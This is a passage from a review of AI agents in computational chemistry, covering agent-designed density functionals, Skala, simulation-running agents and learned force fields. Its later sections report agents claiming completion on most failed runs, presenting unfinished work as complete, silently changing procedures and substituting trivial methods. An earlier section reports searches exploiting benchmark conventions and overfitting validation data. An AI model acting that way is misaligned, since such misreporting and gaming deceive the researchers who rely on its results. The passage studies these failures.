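where w compares the electrons' kinetic energy with that of a uniform gas, and u measures how steeply the density changes. Both are zero in a uniform gas, so the factor is then 0.85. The missing 0.15 is there because ωB97M-V is a hybrid functional: it takes 15% of the short-range exchange, and all of the long-range exchange, from a more expensive calculation using the electrons' orbitals.

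Mardirossian and Head-Gordon let a computer choose the terms. Each of the three factors has 45 possible terms if it can include powers of w up to 8 and of u up to 4, so there are 2¹³⁵, or more than 10⁴⁰, ways to choose among all 135. They picked the final formula, ωB97M-V, which has 12 fitted parameters, from about 10 billion candidates. They fitted the candidates to 870 reference energies, compared them on another 2,965 and kept 1,152 for a last test. Liang and Head-Gordon (2025) tested 29 functionals on a newer and larger benchmark in *Gold-Standard Chemical Database 137 (GSCDB137)*, and ωB97M-V was the most balanced of its type. (Head-Gordon helped to create both the functional and the benchmark.) So the agents started from a formula that an enormous automated search had already found.

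### ByteDance's search

ByteDance's Seed laboratory used nearly the same data, from a database called MGCDB84. As Duston, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Density Functionals*, describe it, the agents could rewrite the three correction factors but not the exact exchange or the term for weak long-range attraction. Each round had five steps:

1. A language model reads an existing formula, the history of that formula's ancestors and a list of ideas that have repeatedly failed. It then writes a plan for a change.
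2. The model turns the plan into code and checks that the code runs.
3. A conventional optimiser fits the formula's free parameters to the training reactions.
4. The program calculates the error on a second set of reactions and gives the formula a score.
5. The model compares the result with the plan and records why the change worked or failed.

Machine-learning researchers call the second set of reactions the validation set, although using it involves no new measurements. The score was

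(3.45/J) × 0.9ⁿ,

where J is the validation error in kcal/mol and n is the number of physical or numerical checks that the formula fails. A formula that failed one check therefore needed a 10% lower error to tie with one that passed them all.

The search ran for 400 rounds with four separate populations of formulas ("islands"). The program picked the formula to modify at random 80% of the time, instead of from among the best, to give unpromising ideas time to develop. In round 18, for example, an agent replaced the correction factors with fractions. The error fell, but the exchange factor no longer equaled 0.85 in a uniform gas. The model recorded the cause, and in round 106 an agent used fractions for correlation only, with a denominator that could never fall below 1. In round 197, another agent combined this correlation formula with an exchange formula from a different lineage. The result,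 SAFS26-a, had a validation error of 3.65 kcal/mol, and no formula from the next 200 rounds had a lower one.

The agent's explanation for that success was partly wrong. It credited a spin-dependent exchange term, but the spin dependence had no effect because of an oversight in the code.

| Functional | Origin | Validation error | Test error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ωB97M-V | Search over power series, 2016 | 4.02 | 3.64 | 4.07 |
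| GAS22 | Evolutionary search, 2022 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 3.77 |
| SAFS26-a | Seed 2.0 agents, three physical checks | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| SAFS26-b | Seed 2.0 agents, physical and grid checks | 3.78 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| SAFS26-x | Seed 2.0 agents, no checks | 3.95 | 3.49 | 3.81 |
| AFS26-a | GPT 5.4 agents, three physical checks | 3.74 | 3.78 | 3.90 |
| AFS26-b | GPT 5.4 agents, physical and grid checks | 3.65 | 3.96 | 3.90 |

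The errors are in kcal/mol but weight some kinds of reaction far more heavily than others, so they cannot be compared with the 1 kcal/mol threshold for chemical accuracy. The combined error can be higher than both of the others because it leaves out a set of rare-gas pairs.

SAFS26-a has a combined error about 9% lower than that of ωB97M-V. It has 50 fitted parameters and fails the grid test, which checks that the energy hardly changes when the program divides space more finely. SAFS26-b has 19 parameters, passes all four checks and has a combined error about 6% lower than that of ωB97M-V.

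But the combined error includes the validation reactions, which the search used to choose the winner. On the test reactions, which played no part in the search, SAFS26-a is about 6% better than ωB97M-V, while GAS22 is 12% better. GAS22 came from SyFES, a program that He Ma and colleagues built in 2022 to mutate formulas semi-randomly, without a language model. GAS22 misses the uniform-gas value slightly, at 0.862 instead of 0.85.

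Duston and colleagues also took a shortcut by calculating every energy from electron densities that ωB97M-V had already produced. Normally, a DFT program uses the functional to find the density as well as the energy, and repeats the calculation until the two are consistent. The researchers say that self-consistent calculations with the new functionals are a necessary next step.

### How the searches exploited the benchmark

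Three of the four checks test physics. Swapping the electrons' "up" and "down" spin labels must not change the energy. The exchange factor must have the right value in a uniform gas, and it must stay the same when all distances grow or shrink in the same proportion. The fourth check is the grid test.

When Duston and colleagues ran the search without penalties, every top-scoring functional in one run broke at least three of the four rules, and most broke all four. SAFS26-x, the best of the unconstrained functionals, includes a term proportional to the difference between the up and down densities. Swapping the up and down labels changes the functional's energy density by up to 350 times the permitted amount. The optimiser kept the term because it reduced the error for molecules with unpaired electrons, such as oxygen. Chemistry programs usually label unpaired electrons "up", so the term probably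 marked those molecules. Another term depended on the spacing of the grid points, and a finer grid changed some energies by 0.1 kcal/mol, about seven times the limit.

SAFS26-x has a lower test error than ωB97M-V, even though its formula is physically impossible. The test reactions come from the same database as the training reactions, and the program computes them with the same conventions, so a trick that exploits those conventions also lowers the test error. Duston and colleagues caught the problem only because they knew which rules a functional must obey and had written checks for them.

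Enforcing the rules did not prevent overfitting. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 found AFS26-b, which matched SAFS26-a's validation error of 3.65 but had a test error of 3.96, higher than that of its starting formula, ωB97M-V. GPT 5.4 tended to make small changes to the best formula so far rather than use the one it was given.

ByteDance's own model, Seed 2.0, did the same when Duston and colleagues used a single island and had the program mostly pick the best formulas as parents. One agent copied 61 of its formula's 65 numbers from the parent, froze them and fitted only the other four. That formula reached the lowest validation error of any run, 3.64, but its test error was 4.09. Over hundreds of rounds, the search had kept whichever changes happened to suit the validation reactions, which had much the same effect as fitting to them. Extending the search with the grid check from 400 to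 800 rounds lowered the validation error slightly but raised the test error substantially.

### A search that never saw the benchmark

Keeping a benchmark out of the search is one way to stop agents from exploiting it. Adhikari, Parker and colleagues (2026) took this approach with the functional r2SCAN in *Agentic AI for Density-Functional Development*. r2SCAN needs little compute, and its designers relied on exact mathematical conditions instead of fitting it to molecules or solids. It gives fairly good energies and structures, but for many semiconductors and insulators it underestimates the band gap, the energy needed to free an electron so that it can carry current.

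Earlier work had shown that band gaps tend to widen when a functional responds more strongly to the iso-orbital indicator, which shows whether a single orbital accounts for the density at a given point. Adhikari and colleagues made the strength of this response the goal of their search, so they needed no measured or calculated band gaps. They prepared 168 correction terms and allowed up to three at a time, which gives about 800,000 combinations. A multiplier switched off every correction in two situations where r2SCAN already has the right form. One copy of GPT-5 proposed combinations and a second criticised them, rejecting 330 of 1,738. An optimiser then set the coefficients, and ordinary code checked the physical conditions.

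For comparison, the group also chose combinations at random. Later checks rejected 24.6% of the random candidates but only 0.6% of the agents'. The agents' best candidate raised the response by 33% over r2SCAN, compared with 26% for the best random one. This is the clearest evidence from any of the three projects that a language model's knowledge of the subject helped, although the random search could not learn from its results.

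The top-ranked functional, r2SCAN+, reduced the average band-gap error on 24 solids from 1.26 to 0.96 electronvolts, which is still nearly as large as silicon's band gap of about 1.1 electronvolts. It also reduced the error on 329 reactions, which the search had not used, from 4.79 to 4.42 kcal/mol. However, it predicted the spacing between atoms in crystals less accurately, at roughly the level of PBE, a simpler functional from 1996. The search's goal had not included crystal spacing.

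### O159

The Carnegie Mellon project went furthest in testing its result. In *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange–Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation*, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra the same data and about 400 fits each. The Opus agents passed the first accuracy threshold with about a fortieth of the tokens the GPT-6 Astra agents used, and they found the better functional. This functional, called O159 after its place in their record, has 13 fitted parameters.

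Its new part multiplies the same-spin correlation factor by

1 + (β₀ + β₂w²) × r/(1 + r⁴),

where r is the radius, in units of 0.53 ångströms, of a sphere that would contain one electron of that spin at the local density. Fitting gave about −0.255 for β₀ and −0.266 for β₂. Where the density is very high, r is close to zero, and where it is very low, r⁴ is huge, so in both cases the multiplier is close to 1. In between, it reduces the factor by up to 15–30%, depending on w. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani call this a density window.

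To find out how much the window contributes, they used a version in which an agent had removed it and refitted everything else. The validation error was then 3.48 instead of 3.33. But the test error was 3.87, compared with 3.82 for O159 and 4.31 for ωB97M-V, so about nine-tenths of the improvement on the test reactions does not need the window. The version without it already used a same-spin formula of the type found in GAS22. (ByteDance had moved some difficult reactions of carbon clusters out of the test set, so the two projects' errors are not directly comparable.)

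#### Agents against random mutation

Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani also reran SyFES, starting from GAS22 and stopping after 400 fits. None of its new formulas beat GAS22's validation error of 3.46. Several of the agents' formulas did, including O159 (3.33) and one from GPT-6 Astra (3.36). A later Opus formula, O396, reached 3.14, but it was designed using an analysis of errors on the validation reactions, and it was slightly less accurate than O159 on the test reactions.

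The comparison favoured the agents in several ways, most of which the paper lists. The agents could use the density itself as an ingredient, which SyFES could not. Their prompt suggested corrections that depend on the density, and their reference sheet included SAFS26-b, which has such a correction. Without such ingredients, the agents did hardly any better than GAS22. Refitting the same formula from different starting points could change the validation error by up to 0.09, which is most of O159's lead over GAS22. On the test reactions, GAS22 was again the most accurate, at 3.60. The agents' real advantage over SyFES was that they could run controlled experiments, such as moving the window to opposite-spin correlation to see whether it still helped.

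#### Self-consistent and external tests

Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani then ran O159 self-consistently on all 5,930 molecular systems that the database requires. The test error was 3.805, 11.7% lower than ωB97M-V's 4.309. O159's error was within 0.013 of the value from fixed densities, so ByteDance's shortcut made little difference, at least for this functional. GAS22, run the same way, had an error 16.7% lower than ωB97M-V's.

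Most of O159's advantage disappeared on an external test, which used 36 of the datasets in Liang and Head-Gordon's benchmark, with 2,734 reference values in all. The score is the average of each dataset's error divided by a fixed standard for that dataset, so lower is better. O159 scored 1.139 and ωB97M-V 1.144, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. On the 20 datasets with no counterpart in MGCDB84, O159 scored 1.269 and ωB97M-V 1.290, but ωB97M-V was slightly ahead when one set of total energies for heavy atoms was excluded. GAS22, the best of the three on the original test reactions, had the worst score across all 36 datasets, at 1.190.

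A chemist would gain very little from O159 on average, judging by the external result, which is the better guide. More than half of the original 1,152 test reactions compare shapes of similar molecules, mostly amino acids, so the 11.7% improvement on them may not carry over to other chemistry. Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani did not yet understand the window well enough to know where to trust it. Before calculating how it would affect 23 of the external datasets, they wrote down a prediction for each. They were right for 14, but would have been right for 17 if they had predicted an improvement every time.

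They also found an error in their code that made one formula's values four times too small at very low densities. Functionals passed all four checks with or without the error, so only a comparison with the correct formula could have revealed it. Correcting it did not change any reported result.

### Microsoft's neural functional

Microsoft improved accuracy mainly by producing more data. Its functional, Skala, replaces the short formula with a neural network that has 385,217 parameters. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained the latest version, Skala-1.1, on about 400,000 energy differences, compared with the 870 used to fit ωB97M-V. At each point in a molecule, the network starts with the same kind of information that a fast functional such as r2SCAN uses. It then passes information between points through each atom,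 so it can learn how the energy at one point depends on the density elsewhere. In trials without this step, the error was about twice as large.

On GMTKN55, a standard benchmark of 55 datasets, Skala-1.1 has a weighted error of 2.80 kcal/mol, compared with 3.23 for ωB97M-V and 7.25 for r2SCAN. It ranked first of eight functionals on 32 of the datasets. On a graphics processor, the exchange-correlation part of the calculation takes at most 30% longer with Skala than with r2SCAN, while hybrid functionals take three to six times as long as Skala. The agents' functionals that built on ωB97M-V are also hybrids, so they take as long to run as it does. Skala has therefore advanced practical chemistry more than the agents' functionals have, although nobody has yet run all of them on the same benchmark.

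Skala also learned a physical rule that was not built into it. Correlation must increase the electrons' kinetic energy, because they move faster to avoid one another. When Luise and colleagues trained the network only on the energies needed to break molecules into atoms, it mostly violated this rule for the atoms they checked. After training on the full dataset, it followed the rule consistently. Broader data can partly replace explicit checks, but ByteDance's agents had only a few thousand reactions.

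These results suggest that a shortage of labour is not the main obstacle to better functionals. Agents can now do a functional designer's routine work, but with a fixed set of reference energies they gained only a few percent, and not reliably. Skala did better with much more data and a new design. Liang and Head-Gordon also found that double hybrids, a type of functional that needs even more computation, have errors about 25% lower than the best hybrids. Agents could still help by producing more reference data or designing better networks, but none of these projects tried that.

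Skala is already available in the simulation package CP2K and will come to several others, according to Microsoft Research's *Broadening access to Skala creates a faster path to predictive DFT*. But in the model's documentation, *skala 1.1*, Microsoft Research says Skala is not a production model and advises users to test it further before relying on it. Support for metals, semiconductors and liquids was still to come in August 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *Microsoft’s Skala AI Model Joins CP2K to Improve Quantum Mechanical Simulations*.

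### Most of the reference values are calculations too

Most of the errors in this research are differences between one calculation and another. Liang and Head-Gordon explain that early benchmarks often used experimental values, corrected to give the energy of the electrons alone, but that reference values now typically come from coupled cluster calculations.

At least 2,158 of the 4,987 values in MGCDB84 (43%) are calculated, based on the list of datasets in Mardirossian and Head-Gordon's paper. Of these, 979 come from W4-11, a collection of very accurate calculations, and 1,179 are energies of two molecules held at fixed distances from each other, which no experiment measures directly. The real share is probably much higher, since many of the other values are also energies of molecules in fixed positions. The clearest exceptions are 61 energies for adding or removing an electron, which chemists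 originally took from experiments. All of the roughly 395,000 energy differences in Microsoft's own collection are calculated.

An 11.7% lower error therefore means that a fast calculation agrees more closely with a slow one. This is useful, but the fast calculation mainly replaces the slow one, not a measurement. The connection to experiment is indirect. Luise and colleagues say their reference methods are accurate to within 1 kcal/mol of experiment. On 183 small molecules for which such methods work well, Skala's average error in the energy needed to separate the atoms is 0.92 kcal/mol. If both errors were close to 1 kcal/mol and in the same direction, they would add up to nearly 2 kcal/mol, enough to change a predicted reaction rate at room temperature almost thirtyfold.

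Researchers can produce more calculated references without a laboratory, which is a great advantage if the aim is to replace experiments. When Luise and colleagues found that Skala predicted the shapes of molecules poorly, they calculated energies for about 20,000 slightly distorted molecules and added them to the training data. They then compared Skala's predictions with three sets of bond lengths based wholly or partly on measurements. Its average errors were 0.003 to 0.009 ångströms, compared with a typical carbon-carbon bond length of about 1.5 ångströms. r2SCAN, an older functional, had errors of 0.004 to 0.012 ångströms and was slightly better than Skala on one of the three sets. Even an older functional is therefore accurate enough for many purposes when predicting the shapes of small molecules.

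Calculated reference values are least helpful for the molecules where chemists most need them. Coupled cluster is unreliable for many compounds of iron and other transition metals, which are common in catalysts. Luise and colleagues say that producing accurate reference data at scale for molecules with this problem will require new scientific advances. Liang and Head-Gordon removed questionable values from their benchmark, which makes it more trustworthy but can leave out some of the hardest cases. A functional could therefore score well on such benchmarks and still be badly wrong about an iron catalyst, and for now a chemist would often need an experiment to find out.

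## AI agents that build and run simulation software

The agents that redesigned density functionals changed the physics in a simulation, which most people who run simulations don't do. They choose a method, write an input file, run the program, fix it when it fails and interpret the output. If a shortage of labour is holding simulation back, agents should help most with this kind of work, because much of it is programming that a computer can check. Agents have already taken on large jobs of this kind, such as a project listed by Harvard Physics in which Anthropic's Claude Opus worked for several days on a program that predicts statistical properties of the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

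### From a chemist's request to a result

Quantum chemistry programs are hard to use well, even for chemists. El Agente Quntur, from the University of Toronto, takes a request in ordinary language and operates one of these programs, ORCA, on the chemist's behalf. Pérez-Sánchez, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *El Agente Quntur*, describe 58 agents organised like a research group. A request for the height of a reaction barrier, for example, would pass through the group roughly like this:

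1. A lead agent searches the literature and ORCA's documentation, chooses a method and divides the work into steps.
2. A geometry agent builds three-dimensional structures of the molecules.
3. A quantum chemistry agent writes the input file, with advice from agents that specialise in particular methods, and submits the job.
4. If the calculation fails, the agent reports the failure to the lead agent, which can revise the plan or reassign the work.
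5. Another agent extracts the numbers from the output, and the lead agent interprets them and compares them with published results.

The result still needs a chemical check, because a search for the top of the barrier can find the top of a different reaction's barrier. Quntur can run the standard test, which follows the path downhill in both directions to see which reactants and products it connects.

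Pérez-Sánchez and colleagues gave Quntur 17 exercises, ranging from undergraduate problems to research questions, and ran each one five times. Experts marked the planning, molecular structures, input files and their execution, and final analysis. Quntur averaged 90.5 out of 100. Claude Code, a general coding agent, averaged 61.7 with the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, although it had basic instructions for ORCA and could search the web. It also used about four times as many tokens. Quntur's advantage therefore came from how its designers organised the work and the chemical guidance they built in. Newer models might need less of that help.

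The 90.5 is an average mark, not the share of exercises Quntur got right. The experts also marked whether the procedure was defensible, which is different from whether the answer agrees with an experiment.

Argonne National Laboratory's *AI agents assisted end-to-end materials simulations* describes a similar team of agents for molecular dynamics, which simulates how atoms move. The agents operate the modelling tools and analyse the results, so a novice can run simulations that used to require an expert. Argonne says this improves throughput, repeatability and scalability. However, the agents would improve all three just as much with a force field that was wrong for the material, and a novice is less likely than an expert to notice that error.

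### Agents that write their own tools

Quntur relies on 34 tools that people designed, and extending such a system to a new field usually means building more. *El Agente Forjador* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes another Toronto system, which writes its own tools and divides the work into four stages. The first agent compares the task with the existing tools and specifies any that are missing. The second reads the source code of the installed chemistry software, writes each new tool as a Python function and tests it until it passes. The third combines the tools to do the task, and the fourth checks the report and sends the work back if something is missing.

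Forjador accumulates tools that it can reuse in later tasks. To find the shape of a methane molecule, for example, it needs a tool that turns a chemical formula in text form into a three-dimensional structure. For a later task about the acidity of acetic acid, it can reuse that tool and add others for the effect of the solvent. Zhang and colleagues also require every tool to stop with an error message when something goes wrong, instead of substituting a default value. This rule is sensible because a wrong default can produce a believable but incorrect number.

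Forjador was tested on 24 tasks, 13 in undergraduate-level quantum chemistry and 11 in quantum dynamics. Reusing a library of tools cost 33% to 78% less than writing new ones for each task, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Claude Opus 4.6 had built the library, and weaker models that used it gained up to 16.5 percentage points in success rate. So a strong model could write and debug a tool once, and cheaper models could then run it many times.

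The agent that writes a tool also writes its tests, so if it misunderstands a formula, the same error could appear in both and go undetected. A separate agent reviews each tool, but it may share the misunderstanding.

#### Predicting the error before writing the program

A general-purpose package has to work for any molecule, which makes it slower than a program written for one. Until recently, few calculations justified the labour of writing such a program. *Born for the Task* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents MakoBORN, a system in which agents write a dedicated program for each large calculation.

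The main example is a chain of 862 carbon atoms with 1,726 hydrogens. The calculation uses the Hartree–Fock method, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of all the others. A programmer can speed it up with many numerical shortcuts, which can be combined in a huge number of ways. MakoBORN predicts in advance how fast and how accurate a combination will be. Normally, the only way to find out would be to run it on the full molecule, which can take days.

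To predict the error, it uses the fact that each shortcut causes mistakes locally, so the total grows by a nearly constant amount per carbon atom. Han and colleagues fitted straight lines to the errors for chains of up to 51 carbons, and the lines predicted the errors for an 86-carbon chain to within 2%. For the runtime, MakoBORN counts how many operations of each kind the full molecule will need and measures how fast the computer performs them. The predicted time is then

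T = W₁/R₁ + W₂/R₂ + …,

where each W is an amount of work and each R is the speed for that kind of work. These predictions were within 8% of the measured times. Extrapolating from the runtimes of small molecules was off by as much as 79%, because the program can skip a growing share of the work as the molecule gets larger.

MakoBORN then picked the fastest combination with a predicted error below 0.06 kcal/mol. It estimated that an ordinary implementation would take 5.6 hours. Coding agents reduced this to 1.41 hours, partly by building the first guess at the electron density from already solved fragments, which cut the number of iterations from 14 to 6. PySCF, an open-source package, cannot run a molecule of this size, but Han and colleagues estimate that it would have needed about 109 hours. Even with the 9.7 hours of development included, a single run was nearly ten times as fast as that.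 For a piece of DNA, MakoBORN's program took 8.1 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated two months for the standard route.

These results are good evidence that labour constrained large calculations. But the limit of 0.06 kcal/mol is relative to the exact solution of the Hartree–Fock equations. These equations leave out the correlation energy, so they seldom reach chemical accuracy, even for energy differences between similar structures. MakoBORN's program therefore gives very accurate solutions to equations that only roughly describe the molecule. Chemists mostly use Hartree–Fock as a starting point for better methods, and Han and colleagues name other physical models as the next step.

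### One description, several simulations

Agents work from text descriptions that leave a lot out. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences using JutulGPT, an agent that sets up simulations of oil and water flowing through underground rock.

In a simple test, the agent had to write two simulations of water pushing oil across a square field, one in which the water sweeps the oil out efficiently and one in which it does not. The agent looked up examples and wrote the code, and an automatic code checker found nothing wrong. The simulator then rejected the code because the agent had supplied the fluid densities in a form the function did not accept. The agent read the error message and corrected the line, and the program ran in 33 seconds.

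The agent made another mistake that would not have produced an error message. While planning, it wrote that thin water pushing thick oil is the efficient case, but it is the inefficient one, because thin water tends to slip past thick oil. Its later explanation was correct. If the agent had kept the mistake, both simulations would still have run, but with their labels swapped.

Lie and colleagues then had the agent build a more complicated reservoir model with 300,000 cells, four wells injecting water and three producing oil. The agent asked about missing details, such as the porosity of the rock, before it wrote the code. Afterwards it described the finished model as detailed instructions for reproducing it, as a technical report and as a short paragraph like those in journals. Three new agents each rebuilt the model from a different one of these descriptions. All three versions ran and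 looked physically plausible, but none was the same as the original.

The model rebuilt from the technical report produced a very different flow. The fluids in the original model were compressible only because neither the user nor the agent had specified their compressibility, and the simulator had used its default. The agent therefore did not list compressibility among its assumptions, and the report did not mention it. The agent that rebuilt the model set the compressibility to zero. In the original model, pressure squeezed the oil until its density was closer to that of water, and the two fluids mixed in a patchy pattern. In the rebuilt model, the water sank below the oil and ran along the bottom layer. An engineer deciding where to drill could draw different conclusions from the two models.

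The short paragraph gave worse results. It wrongly listed the model's densities as constant. The agent working from it also moved the producing wells and changed the shape of the rock dome, which altered how much fluid the reservoir held. Even with the detailed instructions, the new agent produced a different pattern of rock properties because it used the same random numbers in a different order. That made little difference here, but it could matter in rock with connected channels.

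JutulDarcy, the simulator in these tests, finishes a run only if it has conserved mass and solved its equations to a set tolerance. A completed run therefore verifies that the simulator solved the equations it was given. Lie and colleagues call such a run a certificate of physical validity, which is too strong, since the compressible and incompressible models both ran to completion but gave different answers.

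Human modellers have the same problem. Lie and colleagues cite a comparison in which 18 teams simulated the same underground carbon dioxide store from an unusually detailed description. The teams' unreported choices affected the results at least as much as their reported ones. An agent does leave a complete log and the exact code, so researchers can rerun the original model instead of rebuilding it from a description.

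#### Wrong values in valid files

In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, studied the same step with more tasks. They worked mainly with GEOS, which simulates processes such as carbon storage and hydraulic fracturing. Its input files use a large specialised vocabulary. They gave Claude Code a short reference sheet of GEOS terms, a documentation search tool and an automatic check of the file format. In some versions, the agent could not finish until its files passed the check.

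Each set of files received a score from 0 to 1 for its similarity to a reference set, with zero for an empty or unreadable set. On ten difficult tasks not used during development, plain Claude Code averaged 0.720 and the best version averaged 0.789. Another version averaged 0.768, but its scores varied only about a sixteenth as much between runs as those of plain Claude Code. Most of the improvement came from two tasks that plain Claude Code had sometimes failed completely.

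The help did not produce fully correct files more often. On an easier set of tasks, plain Claude Code produced an essentially perfect set of files in 7 of 51 runs, and the improved versions that Ho and colleagues report did so in 6. Wrong values stayed about as common. The format check can reject a missing section, but it accepts a physically wrong permeability. A single wrong value also barely lowers the similarity score, although it could completely change the simulation's result.

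The agent still saves substantial time. On one easy task, a geoscientist new to GEOS needed about three hours to reach a score of 0.93, while the agent scored at least 0.90 in about five minutes. A GEOS developer estimated that an experienced user would need less than half an hour.

Ho and colleagues also removed up to half the text of the task descriptions and let the agent consult a supervisor, a second language model that had the full description. The agent consulted it in 2 of 64 trials. Otherwise it filled the gaps mostly by copying values from example files for similar problems. Benchmark scores fell only moderately because many of the missing values appeared in the examples. A real reservoir may have a permeability that appears in no example, and an agent that copies a value instead of asking for the right one will not discover the error.

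### Unfinished work reported as finished

Setting up the simulation is only part of a research task. *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 97 complete tasks, each with fixed input data and a list of required results, such as code, tables, figures and a report. In one task, the agent had to measure how fast cells close a wound in 18 microscope images, run the statistical tests and write up the method. An agent passed a task only if it met every requirement, but the average score gave credit for partial work.

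The best two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6, each passed 20 of the 97 tasks, or 20.6%. The weakest passed 3.1%.

| Field | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
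| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

The two fields built around simulation had the highest pass rates, which fits the idea that agents do best where they can find their mistakes by running a program. But Su and colleagues warn against ranking the fields by difficulty, because the requirements differed and some fields had very few tasks. A high average score can also hide many failures. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 91.7 in quantum chemistry, close to Quntur's score on its own exercises, but failed 9 of the 20 tasks.

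The 20.6% pass rate probably understates how useful the work was, because a model could fail a task for leaving an item out of its report as well as for getting an energy wrong. Each model had one attempt per task, and newer models have since replaced the best ones tested. Su and colleagues work for Apodex, an AI company whose model was among the 12 tested and passed at most 12.4% of tasks.

The agents' own reports were nearly useless for telling which tasks they had completed. Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 Claude Code runs for language claiming completion. They found it in 75.5% of the 849 runs that failed and 90.1% of the 121 that passed. A run that claimed completion therefore had about a 14.5% chance of having passed, compared with 12.5% for all runs.

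Some failures go beyond a missing file. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, had agents reproduce 30 published studies, mostly in machine learning. Their system, ABE-Ralph, turned each study's claims, data and methods into a list of requirements, and then checked the agent's results, logs and code against it. The programs ran robustly in 93% of cases, but only 13 of the 30 runs (43.3%) had none of the five kinds of failure that Yu and colleagues looked for:

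- In 16 runs, the agent stopped before doing all the required work but presented it as complete.
- In 6, it changed the procedure without saying so, for instance by training for a shorter time.
- In 5, it replaced the method under study with something trivial.
- In 4, it ran the experiment at such a small scale that the conclusion reversed.
- In 2, it got the right numbers but saved them under the wrong names.

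Some runs had several of these failures. In one run, a text-generating component would not compile, so the agent substituted a program that looked up exact matches, and the scores still came out right. An agent running a simulation could similarly use a coarser grid or stop early, and the output would look normal. ABE-Ralph's own automated checks produced these counts, so the counts may include false alarms and miss other shortcuts. The wrong names are a much smaller problem than a missing method.

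### What experts still had to supply

OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) reports more favourable results from eight real software projects, mostly in the life sciences. In one, GPT-5.5 replaced the outdated build system of cyvcf2, a library for reading files of genetic variants. Other projects involved translating whole programs into another programming language or redesigning them for graphics processors. The teams said that agents had greatly sped up their work, but they wrote the case studies themselves, after the fact.

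The experts decided what to build, divided it into small steps and defined what would count as correct. Agents often wrote a first version quickly, but rare cases and small numerical differences took much longer to resolve. OpenAI also reports that agents often expressed confidence in work that contained clear errors. The teams that checked most effectively had an outside reference: the exact output of an older program, the results of an existing tool, or simulated data with known answers.

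Such references make verification fairly easy to automate. An agent can rewrite a program overnight and compare thousands of outputs with those of the old one. This and MakoBORN's predictions suggest that agents will soon do most of the programming in established kinds of simulation, provided that something other than the agent checks the work. But a new program that exactly matches an old one also reproduces the old one's scientific errors. For a system that nobody has simulated well, the reference has to be a measurement. The scores in these projects come from reference calculations, model files, required outputs and experts' marks, so they provide very little evidence about whether a simulation would correctly predict a new experiment.

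*LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models* (Xia, Weyrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by the University of Stuttgart and the drug company AstraZeneca that connected agents to a company simulator of how drug crystals form. The simulator's equations include parameters fitted to the process. A user whose solution was cooling at 5.25 °C per hour asked how to grow crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres. GPT-4o on its own suggested cooling more slowly, which is the usual advice for larger crystals. With the simulator, the agents compared 3 °C with 5.25 °C per hour, found larger crystals at the faster rate and recommended cooling faster than either rate they had compared.

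Xia and colleagues had two senior specialists rate the system's answers by how well they agreed with the specialists' experience. The specialists rated the answers as more correct when the agents could use the simulator. But when a simulator's result contradicts the usual rule, the simulator may have captured something unusual about this drug or may be wrong, and experience does not reliably show which. Growing a batch at each cooling rate and measuring the crystals would answer that question.

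## Learned force fields tested against measured materials

Simulations of minerals are easier to check than simulations of new drug crystals, because mineralogists have already measured the structures of thousands of minerals. Materials scientists have used these measurements to test learned force fields, which are neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. These networks are also the clearest example of simulated data replacing scarce measurements. No instrument can measure the force on every atom in a crystal, so the networks train on forces that DFT programs calculate. The largest training sets contain about 500 million structures.

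### How a learned force field works

Most learned force fields divide the total energy among the atoms:

E = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N.

The network calculates each atom's share of the energy from the types and positions of its neighbours, typically those within 4 to 6 ångströms. Many models also include information about each neighbour's own surroundings, so more distant atoms can have some effect. The force on an atom is the rate at which the energy falls as the atom moves. During training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters until the predicted energies and forces are close to the DFT values for the training structures.

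The simulation program moves the atoms in femtosecond steps, as with a classical force field, and recalculates the forces after each step. It can also let the simulated box grow or shrink until the pressure reaches the target value, which gives the material's density.

The computing time for a learned force field grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. According to Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, these models need several orders of magnitude less computation than the quantum calculations, which makes larger and longer simulations possible. Gawkowski, Artrith and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Mat*, ran 17 simulations with forces calculated directly by DFT, and the longest covered about 21 picoseconds, or 21 trillionths of a second. A small model by Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *ILMlip*, can simulate 10,000 copper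 atoms for nearly 50 times as long in under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. At the speed they measured for MACE-OMAT-0, a larger and widely used model, the same run would take about nine days. *Universal Machine-learning Molecular Dynamics at the Speed of Empirical Potentials* (2026) reports simulations of 2 billion atoms on 1,024 graphics processors.

### How DFT's errors reach the model

A learned force field can differ from experiment for two reasons:

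model − measurement = (model − DFT) + (DFT − measurement).

More training data and larger networks can bring a model's predictions closer to DFT values, but they don't reduce DFT's own error against measurements, because the network learns to reproduce the DFT values. Most models that cover the whole periodic table were trained on calculations with PBE, a simple functional from 1996. PBE's formation energies, the energies released when crystals form from their elements, differ from measured values by 50 to 200 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, according to *Matlantis-PFP v8* (Shinagawa, Takamoto and colleagues, 2026). (One kilocalorie per mole is about 43 meV.) The latest models match PBE to within tens of meV, so matching it more closely would do little to improve their predictions of formation energies.

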